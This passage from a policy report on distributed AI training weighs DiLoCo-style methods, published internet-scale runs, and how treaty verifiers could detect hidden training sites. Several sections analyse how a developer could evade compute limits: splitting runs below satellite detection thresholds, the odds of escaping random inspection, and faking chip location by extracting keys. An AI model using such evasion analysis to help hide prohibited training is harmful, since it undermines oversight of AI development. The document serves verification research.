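*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version designed for much slower connections. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a startup that develops decentralized training. "Gossip" means that workers average their models in pairs instead of all at once. If one exchange fails, those two workers' models differ somewhat more than they otherwise would, but no worker has to start again.

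One method splits synchronization into two parts. The first averages the parameters from the end of the previous round across all workers and runs in the background while they train. The second averages the latest differences between randomly chosen pairs of workers, which have to wait for it to finish. A developer can skip the second part to save time, but the workers' copies of the model will then differ more.

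The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight single chips, synchronized every 100 steps, and simulated the network. The table gives the share of time the chips would spend computing if they were linked at 200 Mbit/s, and the perplexity after 30 billion tokens.

| Method | Time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1% | 14.85 |
| DiLoCo | 53% | 15.52 |
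| Background and pairwise averaging | 66% | 15.60 |
| Background averaging only | 100% | 15.91 |

At that speed, Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens would take 29 weeks with DiLoCo and 16 weeks with background averaging alone. However, background averaging produced slightly worse models than DiLoCo from the same amount of text. At 100 Mbit/s, the background transfer takes longer than the time between synchronizations, and much of the advantage disappears.

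### Why copies drift apart

While the sites train separately, each copy of the model adapts to its own data. The longer they wait before synchronizing, the further apart they drift. Under simplifying assumptions, Koneputugodage and colleagues derive a limit on the average squared distance between two copies:

average squared distance ≤ 2 × η² × σ² × H × F

Here η is the inner learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and σ² measures how much gradients vary from batch to batch. F depends on the averaging method. It is 1 for the original DiLoCo, 2 for background averaging alone, and between 1.5 and 2 when pairwise averaging is added.

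Because the formula limits the squared distance, the distance itself should grow with the square root of the interval, H. The measurements fit this well. Raising the interval from 100 steps to 500 increased the largest distance between DiLoCo's copies and their average 2.26-fold, close to the square root of 5 (2.24). Raising it from 100 to 1,000 increased that distance 3.12-fold, close to the square root of 10 (3.16).

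Researchers disagree more about how much this drift harms the model. In the 2023 experiments, lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that larger models tolerated long intervals better than small ones. But in the Pluralis experiments, DiLoCo's perplexity after 10 billion tokens rose from 18.65 at 100 steps to 22.67 at 500 and 28.17 at 1,000.

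Two differences in method may explain much of this. The Pluralis runs of 10 billion tokens lasted about 19,000 steps, so an interval of 1,000 steps allowed only 19 synchronizations. The 2023 runs had 64 at the same interval and started from a model that had already received some ordinary training. Charles and colleagues also adjusted the outer learning rate for each interval and found that longer intervals needed higher rates, while the Pluralis team kept the rate fixed. Still, the conflict shows that a developer cannot count on getting the same model with a very long interval. The 32 Mbit/s in the earlier example depends on an interval of 500 steps, and the evidence that this works well for large models is limited.

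### Quality and the number of copies

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on how quality changes with scale. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies, and searched for the best settings at each size. They used the results to predict settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text.

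| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

A single copy of the model still benefits from the outer optimizer, even though it communicates with no other site. With several copies, the loss rises as more are added, but this increase gets smaller as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters.

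Small percentages can represent a good deal of computation. The researchers fit the loss of ordinary training to the curve

loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where N is the number of parameters and the amount of text grows in proportion to N. On this curve, making up for a loss that is 1.1 percent too high takes a model about 12 percent larger, and about 25 percent more computation. That is the price of using eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters. For four copies at 10 billion parameters, the price is about 6 percent. Neither would deter a determined developer.

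The trend may not continue indefinitely, however. The corresponding curve for four copies predicted that they would slightly outperform ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but in the actual run they did slightly worse. Although the difference is small and the researchers had not searched for the best settings at that size, the result is a reason for caution about claims that the penalty vanishes in larger models.

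The main results also come from synchronizing every 30 steps, which in the earlier example would mean traffic of 533 Mbit/s instead of 32. These results show that moderately rare synchronization does little harm to training, but they are weaker evidence about the very rare synchronization that would be hardest to notice.

The effect of adding sites is a bigger uncertainty. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* offers an explanation for the penalty, which is that updates from different sites point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out when averaged. With 16 sites, the average update is only about a quarter as long as a typical one. Averaging the length and direction of the updates separately reduced the penalty. Even so, a 2-billion-parameter model's score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 percent with 8 learners to 33.6 percent with 16, though its text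 scores hardly changed.

In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained up to 64 copies of their 150-million-parameter model. Each copy trained for the same number of steps, so 64 copies used four times as much computation as 16. The additional computation barely improved the model.

Keeping every site below the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty would require many more copies of the model than most of these experiments used. Performing 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes 290 H100s, which would fill about 18 such sites, close to the tested range. Performing 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes 29,000 H100s, which would fill about 1,800 sites.

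### Memory at each site

DiLoCo requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers for each parameter, the parameter itself and two that the optimizer uses, which take 12 bytes at 4 bytes each. DiLoCo adds two more, the shared parameter from the last synchronization and the outer optimizer's momentum, which raises the total by two thirds to 20 bytes. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this increase on the chips, because they have to hold the extra numbers for only one fragment at a time and ordinary computer memory can hold the rest. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues calculate that the extra chip memory required falls to about 2 percent.

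Each site still needs the basic 12 bytes of memory per parameter, which limits the size of model a small site can train. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model of about 107 billion parameters before allowing for working space. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Charles and colleagues used, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model of about 91 billion parameters, which would barely fit. A run of 10^26 FLOP produces one of about 910 billion, which would need nearly 140 H100s at every site.

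A developer could train a smaller model on more text instead, but this would use its computation less efficiently. It could also store some of the numbers in a shorter format, or divide the model itself among several sites. Pipeline parallelism is the most plausible way to divide it, because each site then needs only some of the layers. But the sites would again have to exchange data in every step, and Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible for that kind of traffic.

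## How large a run has been spread across sites

Most experiments with DiLoCo used models too small to concern a regulator, but companies have also trained much larger models across several sites. Leading laboratories have linked their own data centers with fast private fiber and trained some frontier models across them. Startups and volunteers have trained models over the ordinary internet, but their largest published run used about a thousandth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025.

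### Private fiber between large data centers

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring data center buildings using ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in two to four buildings that together drew 20 to 200 megawatts. GPT-4.5, which Kryś and colleagues give as their example of distributed training, was also trained across neighboring buildings.

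NVIDIA reports a test of training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with some 1,500 chips in each. Training ran at more than 96 percent of the speed of 3,072 chips in a single data center.

Several companies have planned for training across sites on a larger scale. Microsoft wants to connect AI data centers in different regions to train one model together. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected four Google campuses in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Satellite images alone would not settle whether that forecast came true.

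All of these sites are large enough for a verifier to find, but it might assess each one separately. A building with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, well below a threshold of 10^26. Four such buildings together could perform 1.4 × 10^26. A rule about training runs therefore has to count linked sites as one, as the American rule on remote access does.

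### A network of 23 sites

In its study, Epoch AI also considers how far a company could take this approach. It describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The study's title uses the word "decentralized", but one company would run the whole network, so it is distributed training as this report uses the term.

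1. The network would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In 100 days at 30 percent utilization, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4 took.
2. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, of which it would use 4 trillion for each token, and would learn from 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds.
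3. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites would have to exchange their gradients in about a quarter of a second per step.
4. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending a gradient for the full model would take about 190 milliseconds more at 6 million Gbit/s, so the exchange would fit.
5. The fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million. Constructing the data centers would cost $90 billion before the company bought any chips, so the network would add less than 1 percent.

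The required connection has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. The estimate also depends heavily on batch size. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with at most 63 million tokens per batch, while Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion from smaller experiments. If batches that large turned out to waste data, training would need shorter steps and even faster connections.

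Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power for one, because a network has more points of failure and needs more permits. The plan would also do little to conceal a run, because even the smallest site would draw more than eight times as much power as the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier. A company could split the work among thousands of small sites, but Epoch AI sees little benefit in that "except perhaps for concealing them". Small sites would also need different methods, since nobody would lay fiber of this capacity to each one.

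### OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

Documented training runs over the internet began at a much smaller scale. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) reproduced Google's method with publicly available code and trained a model across three countries on two continents, with the chips computing 90 to 95 percent of the time. The largest models in the study had about a billion parameters.

Later that year, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty contributors provided hardware at different times. At its peak the run used 14 servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia.

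Each server trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, before exchanging updates with the others. The exchange time depended on where the servers were.

| Location of servers | Typical exchange | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 1.7 minutes | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 86% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83% |

Some exchanges across three continents took twice as long as the typical one because connections slowed without warning. Single servers could join or leave without much trouble, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint. Closing several sites at the same time might therefore disrupt a run more than closing them one by one, although a developer with a recent checkpoint would lose little work.

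### Covenant-72B

The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. It began in September 2025, and the team announced the finished model in March 2026.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could take part. A validator program checked whether each contributor's update improved the model, chose the best updates for the next average and determined rewards. It accepted at most 20 contributors per round, and about 17 on average. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so even one contributor's hardware would slightly exceed the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

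The contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates compressed 146-fold. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange with 20 contributors took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. They report speed limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads at each node.

These figures are hard to reconcile. With the compression settings in the paper, each update is about 2 gigabytes, and every contributor has to download up to 19 of them. Downloading 19 updates at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. The reported time fits much better if the bandwidth limits applied to each of a contributor's eight chips, which would mean a connection of about 4 Gbit/s in total. The run is therefore weak evidence that a site with an ordinary office connection could have kept up.

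Download traffic can also grow with the number of sites. In this arrangement, each contributor uploads the same amount however many others there are, but downloads an update from every one of them. Each one's download traffic averages about 240 Mbit/s with 20 contributors, and would exceed 2 Gbit/s with 200 unless the developer averaged the updates somewhere else first.

Neither project was secret. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public dashboard. Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a public blockchain and passed every update through the storage service of Cloudflare, an American internet company. A secret run could not rely on a company that might answer a regulator's questions, so these projects show that the training methods work, but not that they would work in secret.

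### Quality against comparable models

Lidin and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). The FLOP totals are calculated from parameter and token counts.

| Model | Where trained | Total FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
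|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge with little more than half the computation, but clearly worse on HellaSwag. Across all seven tests in the paper, it beat LLaMA-2-70B on two and K2 on three. The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B somewhat favors Covenant-72B because LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as Rahman assumes, a conventional run begun two years later should have needed only about a ninth of the computation to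 match LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues note that the models also differ in data and training recipes. Measuring how much distribution hurt performance would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster.

INTELLECT-1 was less impressive. In its developers' tests, it scored slightly higher than Meta's first LLaMA-7B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but lower on HellaSwag, although it took about 40 percent more computation to train. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares it with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of computation and appeared around the same time.

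Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model whose organizers selected the participants, used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Yet its MMLU score is no better than guessing among the four possible answers to each question. The developers were still working on the model, so this may not be its final score. Still, a large run does not guarantee a capable model, especially when the methods are new.

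### Claims of larger runs

A rival company disputes Covenant-72B's record. 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained DiLoCoX-107B, a 107-billion-parameter model, in July 2025. But Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported that the researchers had only partially trained the model, on a network artificially slowed to 1 Gbit/s. The run tested the method at a larger model size but did not produce a finished model over the internet. In its own comparison of the two projects, 0G describes DiLoCoX as a framework and Covenant-72B as a working model that people can download. In March 2026, 0G Labs announced that it had begun training the model again in public.

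BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan by the network behind Covenant-72B to train a trillion-parameter model, about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. Even at the same amount of training text per parameter, the run would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to California's threshold. That would be a very large step up for a network that averaged 17 contributors.

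In June 2026, Pluralis, the startup behind Factored Gossip DiLoCo, used thousands of chips, some in home gaming computers, to train an 8-billion-parameter model, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The opinion piece, from late July, still calls the 72-billion-parameter run the record.

### Distance from the thresholds and the frontier

The table shows compute totals as multiples of the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Covenant-72B. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

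| Rule or model | Total FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Ban begins (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 | 2 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 140 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |

A run twice as large as Covenant-72B would cross the proposed treaty's limit, but the thresholds now in law are much higher. About 140 H100s at a single site could have done the same training in 100 days, drawing less than 0.2 megawatts. At this scale, a developer has little need to spread a run across sites to avoid detection by satellite, though it might still do so to stay below a limit on the number of chips at each site.

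### Epoch AI's forecast for internet training

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI asked whether training runs over the internet could catch up with frontier runs. The largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up after five and a half years.

The most recent runs suggest slower growth. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, and the Covenant-72B team announced its result 16 months later. An eightfold increase in that time is about fivefold per year, the same rate as at the frontier, so the gap would never close at that pace. However, two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one successful run at the scale the Covenant-72B network is planning would change this estimate.

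Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will stop this growth. It calculates that a run like INTELLECT-1 could train a model eight times as large by sending shorter numbers, and only a quarter of them. Because a larger model also needs more text, this would take about 64 times the computation. Exchanging updates while the chips continue to train could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. Together, these steps would raise the computation from 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. Developers have used each technique, but Epoch AI warns that many remain untested at scale or in combination.

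Epoch AI sees a greater obstacle in finding enough hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated protein movements and peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took. The Bitcoin network offers a more optimistic comparison because its participants earn money. Their equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data center capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

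This forecast covers projects that depend on contributors. A state could use its own chips instead, and its difficulty would be obtaining and placing them without the verifier noticing.

### The dispute over extrapolation

Rahman concludes from his simulation that developers could exceed the current thresholds with small, dispersed sites, at a higher cost than in one data center. He acknowledges how far this extrapolates beyond the evidence. The experiments he used to estimate the efficiency of such runs had models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. His largest scenarios involve models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

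Three of Rahman's assumptions favor the evader: the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and never has to repeat any, it is willing to train for up to two years even though the risk of discovery grows with time, and all sites finish their work at the same moment. In practice, the exchanges between INTELLECT-1's servers varied widely. On the other hand, Rahman generally assumed that performance would get worse beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than he had originally thought possible.

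Covenant-72B is a useful but partial test of his model. It is several times larger than the models behind his estimates, but its training run never combined more than 20 updates at once. The number of copies matters most in his simulation because the loss from averaging them is usually the main source of inefficiency.

The existing evidence is discouraging for an evader. When Koneputugodage and colleagues doubled the number of workers from 8 to 16, perplexity after 10 billion tokens worsened from 18.65 to 19.99. Over 200 Mbit/s connections, the share of time spent computing also fell, from 53 to 34 percent.

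Epoch AI has a rough method for extending such results to more copies. It estimates that going from one copy to eight hurts training as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same damage, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of a conventional one. The same extrapolation gives a factor of 2.7 if it starts from a penalty of about 25 percent for eight copies, which Charles and colleagues' results for a 2.4-billion-parameter model imply. The damage may not grow this steadily, and no published run over the internet has combined even a hundred copies.

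Seferis and Fist are less willing to rely on small experiments, and their rule for classifying jobs still treats a fast network as one sign of a large training run. Only larger experiments can settle whether they are right. Until then, their view is more plausible for a run of 10^26 FLOP on very small sites than for one of 10^24, which could be done with about as many copies as developers have already used.

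### Feasible, economical and competitive

A run can be technically feasible but uneconomical. Rahman says the extra cost makes small, scattered sites unattractive today. A company that can legally build one large data center will normally do so, or link a few large ones if it cannot get enough power in one place. The calculation would change under a strict limit, because the alternative would be no run at all. A government might also spend more on a run than a company could afford.

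Crossing a threshold also does not make a model competitive with the frontier. A developer with small sites would have to train a smaller model to fit the available memory, using far more text than is efficient. Rahman calculates that such a run of 10^26 FLOP, after losses from distribution, would produce a model only as good as one from a well-proportioned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about a third of the estimated computation for GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such runs could match current frontier models. He considers the adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more text than is efficient, but the excess here is about 50-fold.

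How far such a model would lag depends on what others are allowed to train. Today it would compete with models from the largest data centers. If other countries respected a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a violator could waste most of its computation and still be ahead. With Epoch AI's sixfold penalty, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be as effective as one of about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the limit.

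## Finding the sites when each is small

Spreading a run over many sites makes each one harder to see but gives the verifier more sites to find. Which effect is stronger depends on how small the sites are, how the verifier searches, and how many people know about them.

### How a verifier searches

Analysts looking for data centers rarely begin with satellite images. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, and then looks for it in images. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A developer hiding a site would not announce it, so the verifier would need some other clue to its location.

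The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding unknown data centers but much better for following construction at a known site. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. An image from May 2024, before Khazna had announced anything, showed two fenced construction yards and nothing to identify the site as a future data center.

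Infrared images show heat, which Wasil and colleagues think is hard to mask. Ansari (2026) is more cautious in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that heat and power use can reveal a large computing site but may not distinguish AI training from a weather model or a financial simulation. Ansari also notes that no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

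Seawater can also hide a data center's heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, yet infrared sensors would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables, and the ships normally broadcast their positions. Large training runs also need constant repairs, which are difficult underwater, so Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely hide a data center on land.

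Other clues come from records and people. A verifier can compare the electricity reaching an area with the known demand there, using grid data obtained through intelligence or meters that an agreement allows. Customs records may show a country importing more AI chips than its declared sites need, and banks could flag large purchases. Baker and colleagues would also ask the companies that supply data centers, which contain many specialized components besides chips. They suggest that inspectors check the design of a declared data center for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Employees, contractors and neighbors may know about a site that no instrument has detected.

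### Coverage and error of Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. The group compares the capacity of the sites it has found with its estimate of all AI chips sold. In late May, the database contained 96 data centers.

Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, covers the United States best, and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that it is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold significant computing power. A government with its own satellites and informants could presumably find more. But the 45 percent consists largely of sites whose owners did not try to hide them, so it is weak evidence of how many hidden sites a similar search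 would find.

Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but the error can be larger if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. Their first estimate for one Microsoft data center in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken another kind of cooling unit for cooling towers. Some large buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, including data centers built to Amazon's standard design, which can each house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

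Epoch AI's survey also lists distant sites separately, counting buildings as one data center only if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. If a training run used sites in several cities, they would appear as separate entries, with nothing to show that they were working on the same model.

### How the signal shrinks

Scher and Thiergart calculate that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes. They doubt that a power reading of this size would help a verifier find a secret site. The table applies the same ratios to sites of different sizes that together hold 29,000 H100s, the number needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It ignores the extra hardware that a distributed run needs.

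| H100s per site | Number of sites | Power per site | Equivalent in US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 1 | 35 MW | 32,000 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 6 MW | 5,500 |
| 290 | 100 | 350 kW | 320 |
| 16 | 1,800 | 19 kW | 18 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Splitting the run among just six sites would therefore put each one below the reliable range. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack clear features.

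More efficient chips would make the run even harder to detect by reducing the power it needs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, the whole run would need about 8.5 megawatts and could fit in one building below the 10-megawatt mark. Chips that a developer hid before an agreement began would not get more efficient, so this problem arises only if the developer can still obtain new ones.

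### More candidates than inspections

A verifier that cannot recognize hidden sites from a distance has to visit possible ones. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten give the estimate's range as 335 to 1,325. The number is probably higher now, because companies have built a great deal since then. The estimate would not include a 6-megawatt site. There are tens of thousands of data centers of all sizes, and most of them contain no AI chips.

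Suppose a country has 20 hidden sites and inspectors visit 18 places a year, as under New START. If they choose at random from a list of 500 candidates that includes all the hidden sites, they have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one in a year. With a list of 20,000, the chance falls to about 2 percent. At 16 chips per site, the candidates would include ordinary offices and workshops, so no useful list would exist.

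Inspectors who had information about where to look would use it instead of choosing sites at random. As sites get smaller, inspectors depend more on tips, purchase records and intelligence to narrow the list of candidates.

### Whether more sites mean more risk

Rahman argues that spreading a run across small sites could still expose it, because someone has to buy, install and maintain the hardware at every site. Any of these people could report the run, and each purchase could attract attention. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that summarizes his research for the institute, calls it "highly unlikely" that such a run could stay secret.

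Suppose that every site has the same chance p of discovery during the run, and that finding one has no effect on the chance of finding another. The chance that the verifier finds at least one of n sites is

chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 18 percent for 20 sites and 63 percent for 100. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration.

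Larger runs need far more sites. In Rahman's cheapest arrangements with sites below the 16-chip limit, lasting up to two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two sites, one of 10^25 needs 34, and one of 10^26 needs about 4,700. If each site had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, the chances of finding at least one would be 2 percent, 29 percent and almost 100 percent. MIRI writes of "tens of thousands" of sites, several times Rahman's largest figure. The argument is therefore stronger for a frontier training run than for a run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty.

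Discoveries of different sites are unlikely to be independent. The same supplier may serve every site, and one accountant may see all the payments. If the sites are all of the same kind, the verifier's instruments may also be unable to detect any of them. The table compares four assumptions that each give an average site a 1 percent chance of discovery.

| Source of the risk | 20 sites | 100 sites |
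|---|---|---|
| Separate at every site | 18% | 63% |
| Half separate, half from one event that exposes all sites | 10% | 40% |
| Equal odds that the verifier's method works (2% per site) or fails everywhere | 17% | 43% |
| Entirely from one event that exposes all sites | 1% | 1% |

When sites share risks, a first discovery is less likely but could be far more damaging. An informant in the purchasing office could reveal every address at once, and an ordinary inspection of one site may uncover evidence that leads to others. However, a run that uses a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing some of its sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites together. MIRI adds that the owner of one small site could deny doing anything prohibited, so finding that site might not expose the run.

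The calculation also assumes that smaller sites are as likely to be found as larger ones. If each of 20 sites with 5,000 chips has a 1 percent chance of discovery, a site with 1,000 chips might have only a 0.2 percent chance. The developer would then need 100 sites, and the chance of at least one being found would still be 18 percent. Splitting a run helps the verifier only if every site carries some risk that does not shrink with its size, such as the chance that a landlord or an electrician asks questions.

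Maintenance adds relatively little to this fixed risk. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B, about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 16 chips would need about three repairs a year. Thirty-four such sites would need fewer than 100 a year, which one or two trusted technicians could handle. A site with 5,000 chips would need more than two a day, so it would need a permanent staff. The number of people who know about a run may therefore depend more on its total hardware than on the number of sites.

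A developer could also use fewer sites for longer. If splitting the work across sites caused no losses, 18 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and three such sites could do it in 600 days. If each site has a 1 percent chance of discovery every 100 days, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 17 percent in both cases. The longer run requires hiding fewer sites but gives informants more time to come forward.

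### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than data centers, because small data centers are too easy to hide and most data centers have nothing to do with AI. Inspecting every medium-sized one would also bring inspectors into buildings that run governments' classified networks. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point to other bottlenecks in chip production. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their smallest features.

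A basic tracking system could work as follows.

1. Owners declare how many AI chips they have and where.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check a random sample of the chips.
3. Factories report every new chip, and inspectors follow it to a declared site.
4. Owners report every sale, move and disposal, while cameras or repeat visits ensure that no chips leave unnoticed.

This needs no new technology, but inspectors need access to factories and data centers. Chips that report their own location could reduce the number of visits. Trusted servers in known places would send a chip a message that only that chip could answer, using a secret key stored inside it. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip over fiber takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Using several servers can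 narrow the area. The check may show that a chip has left a country, but it will not identify the building.

Someone who extracted the key could fake a chip's location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand a capable state with physical access, and they expect secure new chips to take at least two years to develop. An additional processor in a tamper-proof case could allow location checks on existing chips sooner, but technicians would have to install it, so it could not help with chips that nobody has found.

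These existing chips are the main weakness of tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million others were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Chips with a known owner may still be in an unknown location.

If all 20.2 million were H100s and an agreement began by locating 99 percent of them, about 200,000 would still be missing, enough for seven simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. One such run needs about one chip in 700, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs one in 70,000. No plausible first count would be that accurate, so tracking alone could not rule out the smaller run.

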